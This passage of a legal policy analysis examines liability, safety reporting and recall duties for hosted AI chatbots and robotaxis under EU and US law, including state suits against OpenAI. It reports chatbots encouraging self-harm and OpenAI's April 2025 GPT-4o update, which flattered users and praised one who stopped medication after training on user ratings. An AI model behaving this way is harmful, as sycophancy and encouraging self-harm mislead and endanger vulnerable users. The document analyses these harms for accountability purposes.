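The second applies when the company uses its own defective software to provide a genuine service. Like the Danish hospital in *Veedfald*, it may be liable as the maker of something it produced for its own use. Suppose a platform's ranking system fills a person's feed with negative posts and the person develops depression. The platform may be providing a service, but it also made the ranking system. The four criteria are unnecessary in this case because the platform is plainly using its own software.

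The second route may fail where software and service are hard to separate, as with a social media feed, which would hardly be the same service without its ranking. If the Court treated the two separately anyway, the exclusion of services would mean little for online companies, since most of what they offer runs on software they wrote.

The third route starts from Character.AI's phone app, which is undoubtedly a product. The app could do almost nothing without the model on the company's servers, so the model might count as a related digital service and therefore as a component of the app. A dangerous model would then make the app defective, and the court would not have to decide whether the model itself was software or a service.

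The institute itself wonders whether this is too far-fetched, because it treats the small app as the main product and the huge model as an accessory. It would also produce odd results, since two people could have the same conversation with the same model, but only the one who had downloaded the app could use this route. The argument is more useful as a fallback for claimants if the Court rejects the first two.

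### Krone and the treatment of mere information

The directive also excludes information, which reflects the Court of Justice's 2021 judgment in *Krone*, a case about the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung*. A column recommended treating pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only the medium that carried it.

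At first sight the judgment protects chatbots too, since they also give advice in words. The European Law Institute disagrees, and uses three versions of the horseradish story to explain why:

- A platform displays a post in which another person has made the same mistake. The platform has only shown information, so it should be in the same position as the newspaper.
- An AI system writes the recipe itself, combining several sources, and gets the time wrong. The system's own function has caused the injury, and the provider can be liable.
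- Many people have posted the recipe with the correct time, but faulty training makes the system show only the version with the longest time. The provider can be liable here as well, because the fault lies in how the system selects.

On this view, the outcome depends on whether the software merely passed information on or helped produce or choose it. A chatbot that composes a dangerous answer has produced it, so *Krone* would not protect the provider. A chatbot that searches the web and quotes a page word for word is closer to merely passing information on. *Krone* might protect the provider if the page was wrong and nothing suggested a better one, but if the chatbot ignored ten reliable pages, the case looks like the third version.

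The institute also thinks this line avoids a conflict with the EU's Digital Services Act, which exempts companies from liability for hosting what others post. That exemption is for passive intermediaries and does not cover how a platform's own software works.

In *Garcia*, Conway allowed claims about the design of the app and excluded those about the ideas it expressed, which could exclude the chatbot's actual words. The institute, by contrast, would include those words, because generating them is what the software is for. A European court that followed the institute could consider directly whether a chatbot that encouraged suicide was as safe as people are entitled to expect, without having to connect the injury to a design flaw such as a missing age check or a human mannerism.

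### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose an adult with depression talks to a companion chatbot for several weeks. The chatbot encourages self-harm, and the person survives a suicide attempt with serious injuries.

| | US strict liability | US negligence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot have to be a product? | Yes, and courts disagree about whether it is | No | Yes; software counts, but a service does not |
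| What was wrong? | A defective design or inadequate warning | The company owed a duty and was careless | The chatbot lacked the safety the public may expect |
| Can the claim rest on the chatbot's words? | Uncertain | Possibly, subject to free-speech defenses | Probably, if the chatbot generated them |
| What caused the injury? | The defect | The carelessness | The defect, with possible help from presumptions |

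A negligence claim does not depend on whether the app is a product, but it does require a legal duty of care. In Florida, there is ordinarily no duty to prevent another person's suicide without custody of that person, such as a hospital has over a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. Conway relied on a different rule, under which anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app, and Conway found this sufficient.

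An adult's claim might be harder to win than a child's. Much of Garcia's case concerned age checks and characters that insisted they were real people, and she alleged that her son was too young to understand that the character was not real. A company would argue that an adult knew what a chatbot was. The directive's standard is that of the general public, but courts must also consider the needs of a product's intended users. A chatbot marketed to lonely people should therefore have to be safe for vulnerable users.

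US law and the directive also treat warnings differently. A US claimant can sue over a failure to warn, but must show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the dangers. An adult user whose illness affected their judgment would have to allege that they would have stayed off the app themselves. A clear warning would give a company a partial defense in the US, but under the directive it cannot make an otherwise defective chatbot safe.

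In every system, causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because the person performed the final act and other things may have contributed. Before his death, Sewell Setzer had seen a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was causing his problems. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. In a group of that size, some people would harm themselves soon after a conversation even if every reply had been careful, so timing alone proves little. A claimant needs evidence that the chatbot made things worse, for instance that it discouraged the person from seeking help or returned to the subject after the person had moved on.

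The claimant does not have to show that the chatbot was the only cause. The jury in K.G.M.'s case had to find only that Meta's conduct was a substantial factor. In the EU, each country's law determines whether a person's own decision breaks the link between the defect and the injury, so the same conversation could lead to compensation in one country but not another. The directive presumes that a defect caused the damage typical of it, which would help the claimant. If the defect is a tendency to encourage self-harm, an injury from self-harm is typical of it, and the company would have to prove that something else caused the injury.

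Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, though it is unclear how judges would apply fault to somebody who was ill. But the court cannot reduce the company's liability because a third person, such as a bully at school, also contributed to the harm.

Evidence of what the chatbot told the user may be easier to get than evidence from a robotaxi, because the conversation is often still in the user's account. The conversation is usually enough to show what happened but not why, so to prove carelessness the claimant would also need the company's tests and internal warnings. Under the directive, the conversation might be strong evidence of the defect, since the court can judge software by what it did.

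## Who must report and withdraw an unsafe AI system in the EU

Four EU laws could govern whether a company must report a danger from AI that is not sold, and whether an authority can stop that danger. They are the General Product Safety Regulation, vehicle approval law, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. They are separate from the EU's liability rules, which determine who pays after an injury. The four laws treat a robotaxi owned by its maker very differently from a companion chatbot that runs on its provider's servers.

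### The general duty to warn and correct

The General Product Safety Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since December 13, 2024. It covers consumer products, other than food and a few other categories, where no more specific EU law deals with the risk. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a product it has placed on the market is dangerous must correct the problem immediately, inform consumers, and notify national authorities through an online portal called the Safety Business Gateway. Unlike the US vehicle recall rules, the regulation doesn't let a company gain time by putting off a formal decision.

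Article 20 also requires manufacturers to report accidents. When a manufacturer learns that its product has caused a death or serious harm to someone's health, it must notify the authorities of the country where the accident happened without undue delay. Illnesses and chronic health effects count as well as injuries.

The manufacturer must make an unsafe product safe, and recalls and withdrawals are only examples of the corrective measures it can take. The regulation defines a recall as a measure aimed at the return of a product that consumers already have. A withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither fits a hosted chatbot, because its users have no copy of the model to return and no shop has one in stock. The provider can instead make the chatbot safe by changing the software on its own servers or switching the chatbot off.

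National authorities can demand regular progress reports and decide when a correction is complete, whereas Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways in June 2026.

### Chatbots as consumer products

The regulation defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies, paid or free, if consumers are likely to use it. This includes items supplied as part of a service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret the definition as covering intangible items, such as chatbots. They also treat mental health as part of safety, so a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

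The regulation does not cover services, but it does cover products that consumers use during a service. The guidelines' examples include rented bicycles, gym machines and the ink in a tattoo salon. The guidelines contain nothing on where software has to run. Most people use chatbots that run on somebody else's servers, so an exception for hosted software would exclude most uses of the Commission's own example. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree with them.

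If the Commission is right, the provider of a companion chatbot must analyze its risks before release, considering children and other vulnerable users. The provider must also give consumers a way to complain, and must investigate safety complaints and keep a register of them. A provider based outside the EU also needs a business inside the EU that authorities can hold responsible for certain safety tasks.

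The duty to report accidents could be especially important. Suppose a teenager in the EU dies by suicide after months of conversations like Sewell Setzer's. Article 20 first refers to an accident "caused by a product", but then defines the occurrences to be reported as those "associated with the use of a product". A provider that denied causing the death would rely on the first phrase, and a regulator would rely on the second. The regulator's reading serves the purpose of the duty better, because a court might need years to establish the cause. But the provider can report only a death it knows about, and it may first hear of one from the family or the press.

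According to the guidelines, a company has to determine the date of placing on the market separately for each unit of a product. Each dehumidifier is a unit, but it is hard to say whether the unit of a hosted chatbot is an account, a version or the whole service. This matters for chatbots that were available before December 13, 2024, because products that lawfully reached the market under the previous rules may stay there. It is also unclear how substantial modifications affect chatbots. The regulation treats another company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but it does not say what happens when the original manufacturer does so. It would make sense to treat a chatbot with a new model as a new product, at least if the new model changes the risks.

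The other uncertainty is how the regulation fits with the AI Act. The general regulation's recall duty for manufacturers doesn't apply to products on which other EU product legislation imposes specific requirements. The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. On a strict reading, that modest requirement could remove the much broader duty to correct a dangerous chatbot. The Commission evidently reads the text differently, since its guidelines say the general regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. The duty to report accidents applies on either reading.

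If a provider refuses to act, national authorities can order corrective measures. EU market surveillance law also lets them seek to restrict access to a website or app if they cannot otherwise remove a serious risk. This power is useful against a chatbot whose servers are on another continent.

### The exclusion for transport services

Article 2(2)(g) excludes "equipment on which consumers ride or travel" from the General Product Safety Regulation if a service provider directly operates it as part of a transport service. The exclusion does not cover equipment that consumers operate themselves.

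A robotaxi fits this description closely because the company runs the software that drives the car, monitors the fleet and decides where the cars may go, while the passenger only chooses a destination. This control also answers a possible argument from a passenger that nobody "directly operates" a car driven by software. The exclusion does not cover a rental car that the customer drives or a self-driving car that a household buys.

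On its own, the exclusion would create a large gap, because a maker could avoid consumer safety law by selling rides instead of cars. Vehicle approval law makes the gap much smaller, because it sets safety requirements for cars regardless of who owns them and has its own rules on dangerous vehicles. Those rules apply instead of the general regulation even when a consumer buys the car.

The exclusion still has some effect. According to the Commission's guidelines, the general regulation's rules on accident reports, recall notices and consumer remedies also apply to products that have their own EU safety legislation. They could therefore apply to a car that a family buys, but not to an identical robotaxi. Losing the right to a repair or refund hardly matters to a passenger, who doesn't own the car. Losing the accident reports matters less than it otherwise would because vehicle approval law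 also requires them.

### Approval and incident reports for driverless cars

A manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle. A national authority assesses the type, and its approval is generally valid throughout the EU. Approval is required for registering a vehicle and putting it on the road as well as for selling it, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by keeping its cars.

The EU has had specific rules for driverless cars since 2022. In its *Commission Implementing Regulation*, the European Commission expected to have requirements by July 2024 for approving fully automated vehicles in unlimited numbers. But *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) still limits registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year, except for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. At that rate, registering the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November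 recalls would take about three years if they were all of one type.

Broader international rules may eventually help to raise the limit. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No 185 on automated driving systems, which covers cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

The EU's 2022 rules require the manufacturer to run a safety management system and to report on its vehicles once they are in use. It must notify the authorities of safety-critical events without delay, report certain other events that it needs to remedy within a month, and report every year on how safely the system performs. These reports cover some faults that have not caused a crash, which NHTSA's Standing General Order does not cover.

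The March 2026 amendment requires the manufacturer's safety management to cover other organizations that help deploy the driving system, which could include a contractor that provides remote assistance. If a contractor's employee gave a car a wrong answer like the one in Austin, the manufacturer would have to address the error as part of its own safety management.

Several authorities can act against a dangerous vehicle. The authority that approved the vehicle type can withdraw its approval, which mainly prevents the company from adding more cars. For cars already on the road, national authorities can require corrective measures, and restrict or recall the vehicles if the manufacturer does not act. The European Commission can impose measures across the EU. The manufacturer must also correct dangerous vehicles and inform the authorities without waiting for an order.

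Approval of the vehicle does not by itself give a company the right to run a robotaxi service. Member states still control traffic and local transport. Germany, for example, requires separate approval of the area where driverless cars operate. Local authorities could therefore stop a fleet much as California's DMV did, but only in their own territory.

### How the AI Act defines use and recall

The AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell, offer as services or use themselves. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026. The Act defines the main events as follows:

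- Placing on the market is the first time a company makes an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU, for payment or free of charge.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's "own use".
- A recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, after the provider has made it available to deployers.
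- A withdrawal aims to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from becoming available.

A company that builds a system to screen its own job applicants can put it into service without having any customers. The AI Act's definition of recall suits hosted software much better than the one in the General Product Safety Regulation, because the provider can recall a system by switching it off from its own offices.

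Under this wording, switching off an AI system still might not count as a recall in two cases. The first is personal use. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home is not a deployer. The second is in-house use, because a company that uses a system only internally has not made it available to anyone else.

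Article 20 of the Act largely avoids this problem. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 20 Corrective Actions and Duty of Information*, it requires the provider of a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act to correct it, "to withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it". Because disabling is listed separately from withdrawal and recall, the provider has to act even if there is no outside deployer. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities.

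### Serious incidents and high-risk systems

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or because the Act lists its use, such as hiring or credit scoring. The list does not include companion chatbots. It does include emotion recognition based on biometric data, so it might cover a chatbot that inferred emotions from a user's voice, but analyzing the text of a conversation would not be enough.

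Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

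These deadlines start only after serious harm or a breach of rights. A fault like the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses could continue for months without a reportable incident, as long as nobody was seriously hurt.

The article also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This matters for hosted systems because an engineer can replace the faulty version within minutes. The provider still has to correct the danger, so it should inform the authorities quickly and keep a copy of the old version.

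Article 73 refers only to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", whereas Article 20 also mentions systems put into service. An employer that developed its own hiring software and never supplied it to anyone could therefore argue that it had to correct a dangerous fault but did not have to report a serious incident. Article 20 fills part of this gap by requiring the provider to report some risks to the authorities. The July 2026 changes may fill another part, because they require providers of high-risk systems directly supervised by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to report serious incidents to that office. This rule does not mention placing on the market.

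None of this has much effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, mostly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives the same dates for the duty to take corrective action. Article 73 is in a part of the Act that took effect in August 2026, but it is hard to see which systems it could cover until the postponed rules that define high-risk systems apply.

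High-risk systems on the market or in service before the new dates are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. A hosted system that gets a new model every few months is likely to lose this exemption sooner than a machine that stays the same for years.

### Why the AI Act leaves out the robotaxi

The AI Act would normally treat the software that drives a robotaxi as high-risk because it is a safety component. But only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in vehicles and several other products with their own approval systems, and Articles 20 and 73 are not among them.

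The EU intends to add the AI Act's technical requirements to the separate laws for these products. In this context, the July 2026 regulation refers to Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. It does not mention the duty to report serious incidents.

In July the EU moved machinery, including factory machines, into the same carve-out, but it told the Commission to add requirements to machinery law that also reflect the AI Act's provisions on monitoring systems in use and reporting serious incidents. Robotaxis, by contrast, will continue to depend on the reporting rules in vehicle approval law. Those rules already cover some faults that have caused no injury, so this may not matter much.

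### General-purpose models behind chatbots

Even if a chatbot is not high-risk, the provider of its underlying model may have reporting duties. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

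Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The Commission published a reporting form on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The reporting duty does not depend on the postponed rules, so it is probably the only incident duty in the AI Act that applies to an ordinary chatbot today.

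The duty to report under Article 55 falls on the model's provider, which may not be the company that runs the app. If a companion app uses another company's model, the app company may be the first to hear of a suicide but has no duty under Article 55 to report it, and the model's provider may not know what happened. If the app runs on a smaller model without systemic risk, nobody has to report under this article, which makes the duty to report accidents under the General Product Safety Regulation more important.

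The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The corrective measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

The July 2026 changes also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for enforcing the AI Act on chatbots where the same company or corporate group developed both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. Exceptions include AI in vehicles and other regulated products. The office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order the company to keep records. If a company ignores certain orders, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The office can also withdraw or recall a system, but must first notify the national authority responsible for the market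 concerned.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to intervene, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time if a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves. The office also has to find a breach of the AI Act, and a chatbot can be dangerous without breaching it.

Some of the Act's bans could help. One covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability to distort a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm. A regulator might apply it to a companion chatbot that kept lonely children talking, although this would be difficult to prove. Since December 2, 2026, another ban has covered systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to a general chatbot if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.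 The EU's explanatory text suggests these safeguards could include following up on and reporting misuse if the provider keeps control of the system through a website.

For general-purpose models, the Act's scope provision refers only to placing on the market, not putting into service. A company that never offers its model to outsiders may therefore never have a duty to report under Article 55. It could still put a separate AI system built on that model into service for its own use. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

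### Security flaws in hosted software

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to other devices or networks. It also covers remote data processing, but only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed the remote software or was responsible for its development.

A chatbot's phone app usually meets both conditions if the same company developed the app and the model. The app is the product, and the model on the company's servers does the remote processing. If the app company rents access to another company's model, that model was probably not developed under the app company's responsibility and is not part of the product in this sense.

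The law usually does not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a web browser, because there is no separate product for the server to support. Much other hosted software is excluded for the same reason. As a result, the law can cover a security flaw in a model for people who download the app but not for those who use the same model on the website. EU lawmakers left online services themselves mainly to separate network security rules, which apply to certain types and sizes of organization.

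Manufacturers must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. The law as adopted in 2024 required these reports from September 11, 2026, and set December 11, 2027 as the start date for most other requirements. A company would have to report that attackers had taken over its chatbot app and stolen users' conversations, but not that the chatbot had encouraged a user to commit suicide, if there was no breach of security.

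The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles subject to the EU's approval rules, which have their own cybersecurity requirements. The Act therefore doesn't cover a robotaxi's driving system, but it can cover the phone app passengers use to book a ride.

The table shows how the four laws apply to the two systems as of December 2026, assuming the chatbot is for consumers and is not a high-risk system.

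| Law | Maker-owned robotaxi | Hosted companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Does not apply, because of the transport exclusion | Probably applies: the provider must report serious accidents, warn users and correct dangers. The overlap with the AI Act leaves some doubt |
| Vehicle approval law | Applies: the manufacturer must report incidents and correct dangerous vehicles | Does not apply |
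| AI Act | Articles 20 and 73 do not apply to the driving system | Articles 20 and 73 do not apply. The model's provider must report serious incidents if the model has systemic risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply to the driving system, but can apply to the booking app | Applies to security flaws in a downloaded app and usually in the company's own model behind it. Probably does not apply to a chatbot available only in a browser |

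## Consumer protection in place of recall: the states against OpenAI

The United States has no recall procedure written for chatbots, so state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have turned to consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Consumer protection laws ban unfair and deceptive business practices for services as well as goods, so a court can rule on what OpenAI did without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

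### What a state has to prove

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers "providing, offering, or distributing, whether by sale, rental, or otherwise" any good or service, tangible or intangible. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) adds that OpenAI receives valuable data from its users as well as money, which extends the state's claim to people who use ChatGPT for free.

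Under the Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. Under one test that Florida cites, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

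These tests avoid some of the problems that private claimants face. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* have to connect ChatGPT with their son's death. A state that alleges deception can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving what caused any particular death. If the state also wants damages for injuries, it has to prove the injuries and their cause.

### What the states allege

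Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. It alleges that OpenAI:

- falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested
- exaggerated how well it handles complex tasks
- gave it human characteristics, for example through emotive language
- failed to warn of its dangers.

One statement at issue, from marketing aimed at parents, is that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reviewing chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General.

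The eight October suits are separate, but the states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also object to bad tax advice and to AI agents that committed computer crimes.

Kansas and West Virginia rely on their general consumer protection laws, according to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026). The table shows what is distinctive about the other suits. It draws on the Florida complaint, Carolino, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, and Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

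| State | Legal basis | Distinctive claims or requests |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Trade practices act, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per willful violation; seeks to hold Altman personally liable |
| Arizona | Consumer protection law | Calls it unfair to offer unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice |
| Arkansas | Consumer protection and children's privacy laws, negligence, public nuisance | Also claims defective design |
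| Idaho | Consumer protection law | $5,000 per violation; limits on testing and deploying advanced models; incident reports |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | Up to $40,000 per violation; deletion of residents' data; no new tests of advanced models until third parties verify the safeguards |
| Montana | Consumer protection and privacy laws | Alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent |
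| Nebraska | Two consumer protection laws and an online design code for minors | $50,000 per violation of the design code |

Florida and Arkansas have added product claims, which would let them recover without proving carelessness. Florida's complaint states that ChatGPT "is a product", but elsewhere it states that chatbots provide "an online service". Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service makes no difference under the trade practices act, but it could decide the strict liability claims.

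Florida also alleges, in the traditional wording, that the product was defective when it left the company's control. But a model that runs on OpenAI's servers never leaves OpenAI's control, so the court would have to treat the release of each version to users as equivalent to a sale. That seems reasonable, but no other part of Florida's case requires it.

According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida asked in September for a temporary injunction before trial that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Unlike a product recall, which deals with versions already in use, the first request is aimed at versions that do not exist yet. Granting it would give a state trial court remarkable power over a company whose models people use worldwide.

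### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the October suits with a public statement, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes. The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and mentioned parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system can be perfect, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

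OpenAI will probably argue in court that a statement such as "safety is core to our mission" expresses an aim, not a factual claim that can be true or false. That defense is weaker for the promise that teenagers are safe "by default", because a court can compare that promise with what ChatGPT told teenagers. No court has yet found that OpenAI broke any of these laws.

The last part of OpenAI's statement is somewhat persuasive, because a judgment binds only the company that lost, whereas a recall law applies to every maker. When Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state in August 2026, the child-safety measures it accepted did not bind its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

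### Warnings: Italy and DeepSeek

The state suits are at an early stage, so older cases better show what this kind of law can achieve. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free chatbot. It suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that a model can present as fact. DeepSeek's chat page had only a short notice in English that the text was AI-generated and for reference only.

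The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices could apply to DeepSeek even though the service was free and ran on the company's servers. The directive defines "product" to include services, which avoided the dispute US courts have had for years over whether a service counts as a product.

The authority closed the case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian on the chat page. Italian law allows fines of up to €10 million for breaking such commitments. DeepSeek also agreed to work on reducing hallucinations, though the authority accepted that no company can yet eliminate them.

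In about seven months, this gave users a statement of the risk where they would see it, as a recall notice would. But DeepSeek could keep its promise about warnings even if its model made as many mistakes as before. A warning helps someone who can check an answer about train times or tax rates, but it does much less for a person in a mental health crisis, who may be unable to question a sympathetic reply.

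### Removal: the Rite Aid order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek stronger remedies. Since 2019 it has required several companies to delete algorithms or models they had built with data that was improperly obtained or used. Its order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the most useful comparison because the FTC's main concern was that an AI system was hurting people.

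Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it, filled its database with poor images, and did not track how often the matches were wrong. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of others and asked them to leave. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. These customers had not bought the system or agreed to use it, and many didn't know it was there.

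Rite Aid settled in December 2023. The order:

- banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years
- made it delete the images, and any models or algorithms it had developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same
- required it, if it later used a similar system, to tell people when it added them to the database or acted against them because of a match
- required a yearly certification of compliance from its chief executive.

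The FTC treated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition without reasonable safeguards as an unfair practice, so it did not need a false advertisement or a defective product. The order went further than most recalls because it removed the system and kept the company from replacing it. But Rite Aid had already stopped using facial recognition more than three years earlier, and the order did not require it to find the people its staff had wrongly accused.

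Deleting the model would be harder to justify for a general chatbot. The usual reason for deletion is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. If ChatGPT encourages self-harm because of how OpenAI trained it, OpenAI may still have had the right to use the data and may be able to fix the fault. Deletion would also take the model away from everyone who uses it safely. Iowa has asked the court to order the deletion of residents' data, a privacy remedy that would not by itself change how ChatGPT answers.

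The FTC has also become more cautious about restricting AI. In December 2025 it set aside its year-old order against Rytr, a writing service with a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. It concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. It is still investigating chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan writes that in October 2026 it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for information about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Such a demand does not require a company to remove a model, but it can give the agency information that the company had no duty to volunteer.

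### Suspension: ChatGPT in Italy

The fastest of these interventions came from Italy's data protection authority, which ordered OpenAI on March 30, 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for using it in training, and did not check users' ages.

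A hosted chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a shutdown. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on April 28, after expanding its privacy information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asking users to confirm their age.

Like California in its order against Waymo, the Italian authority stopped the service first and set conditions for its return, without having to prove a defect. California's conditions concerned whether the cars could drive safely through construction zones, while Italy's were mostly about privacy. A chatbot could have met Italy's conditions and still given dangerous advice. The age check was the condition closest to product safety, and it relied on users telling the truth about their age.

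### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI removed faulty behavior from ChatGPT without being ordered to. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault known as sycophancy. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

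OpenAI published two explanations. During training, a model receives a score for each answer and learns to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened another one that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

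OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everybody within days, a far better repair than any recall of household goods. The table shows what a recall would have added.

| Part of a recall | What OpenAI did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | Explained the fault publicly | A duty to report, with penalties for leaving things out |
| Count of those affected | Gave ChatGPT's total audience, about 500 million people a week | The number who had used the faulty version, and any injuries |
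| Notice to users | Posted on its website and social media | A message to the people who had received the faulty answers |
| Check of the remedy | Relied on its own tests | Results that somebody outside the company could verify |

Notice matters more here than it did for Waymo's software updates. Updating a car's software ends its passengers' exposure to the old fault, but a person who stopped taking medication because of an approving reply from ChatGPT may still not be taking it after OpenAI has restored the old model. OpenAI could have shown a short message in the accounts of people who had used the update, suggesting that they reconsider any advice about health or other serious decisions. This would have cost little, but it might have alarmed many of the hundreds of millions of recipients who had asked only about minor matters such as recipes.

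A report would also have identified which versions were faulty. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and connects it with several users who came to harm, including Adam Raine. But Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the update the admission was about, so he must have used an earlier version. That version may also have been dangerous, as his parents allege, but OpenAI's explanation of the April 25 update is not evidence that it was.

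This also raises doubt about OpenAI's remedy, which was to return to the previous version of GPT-4o. An outside reviewer would have had to check whether that version was safe, not merely whether it flattered people less than the one it replaced.

### Could the CPSC have required a recall?

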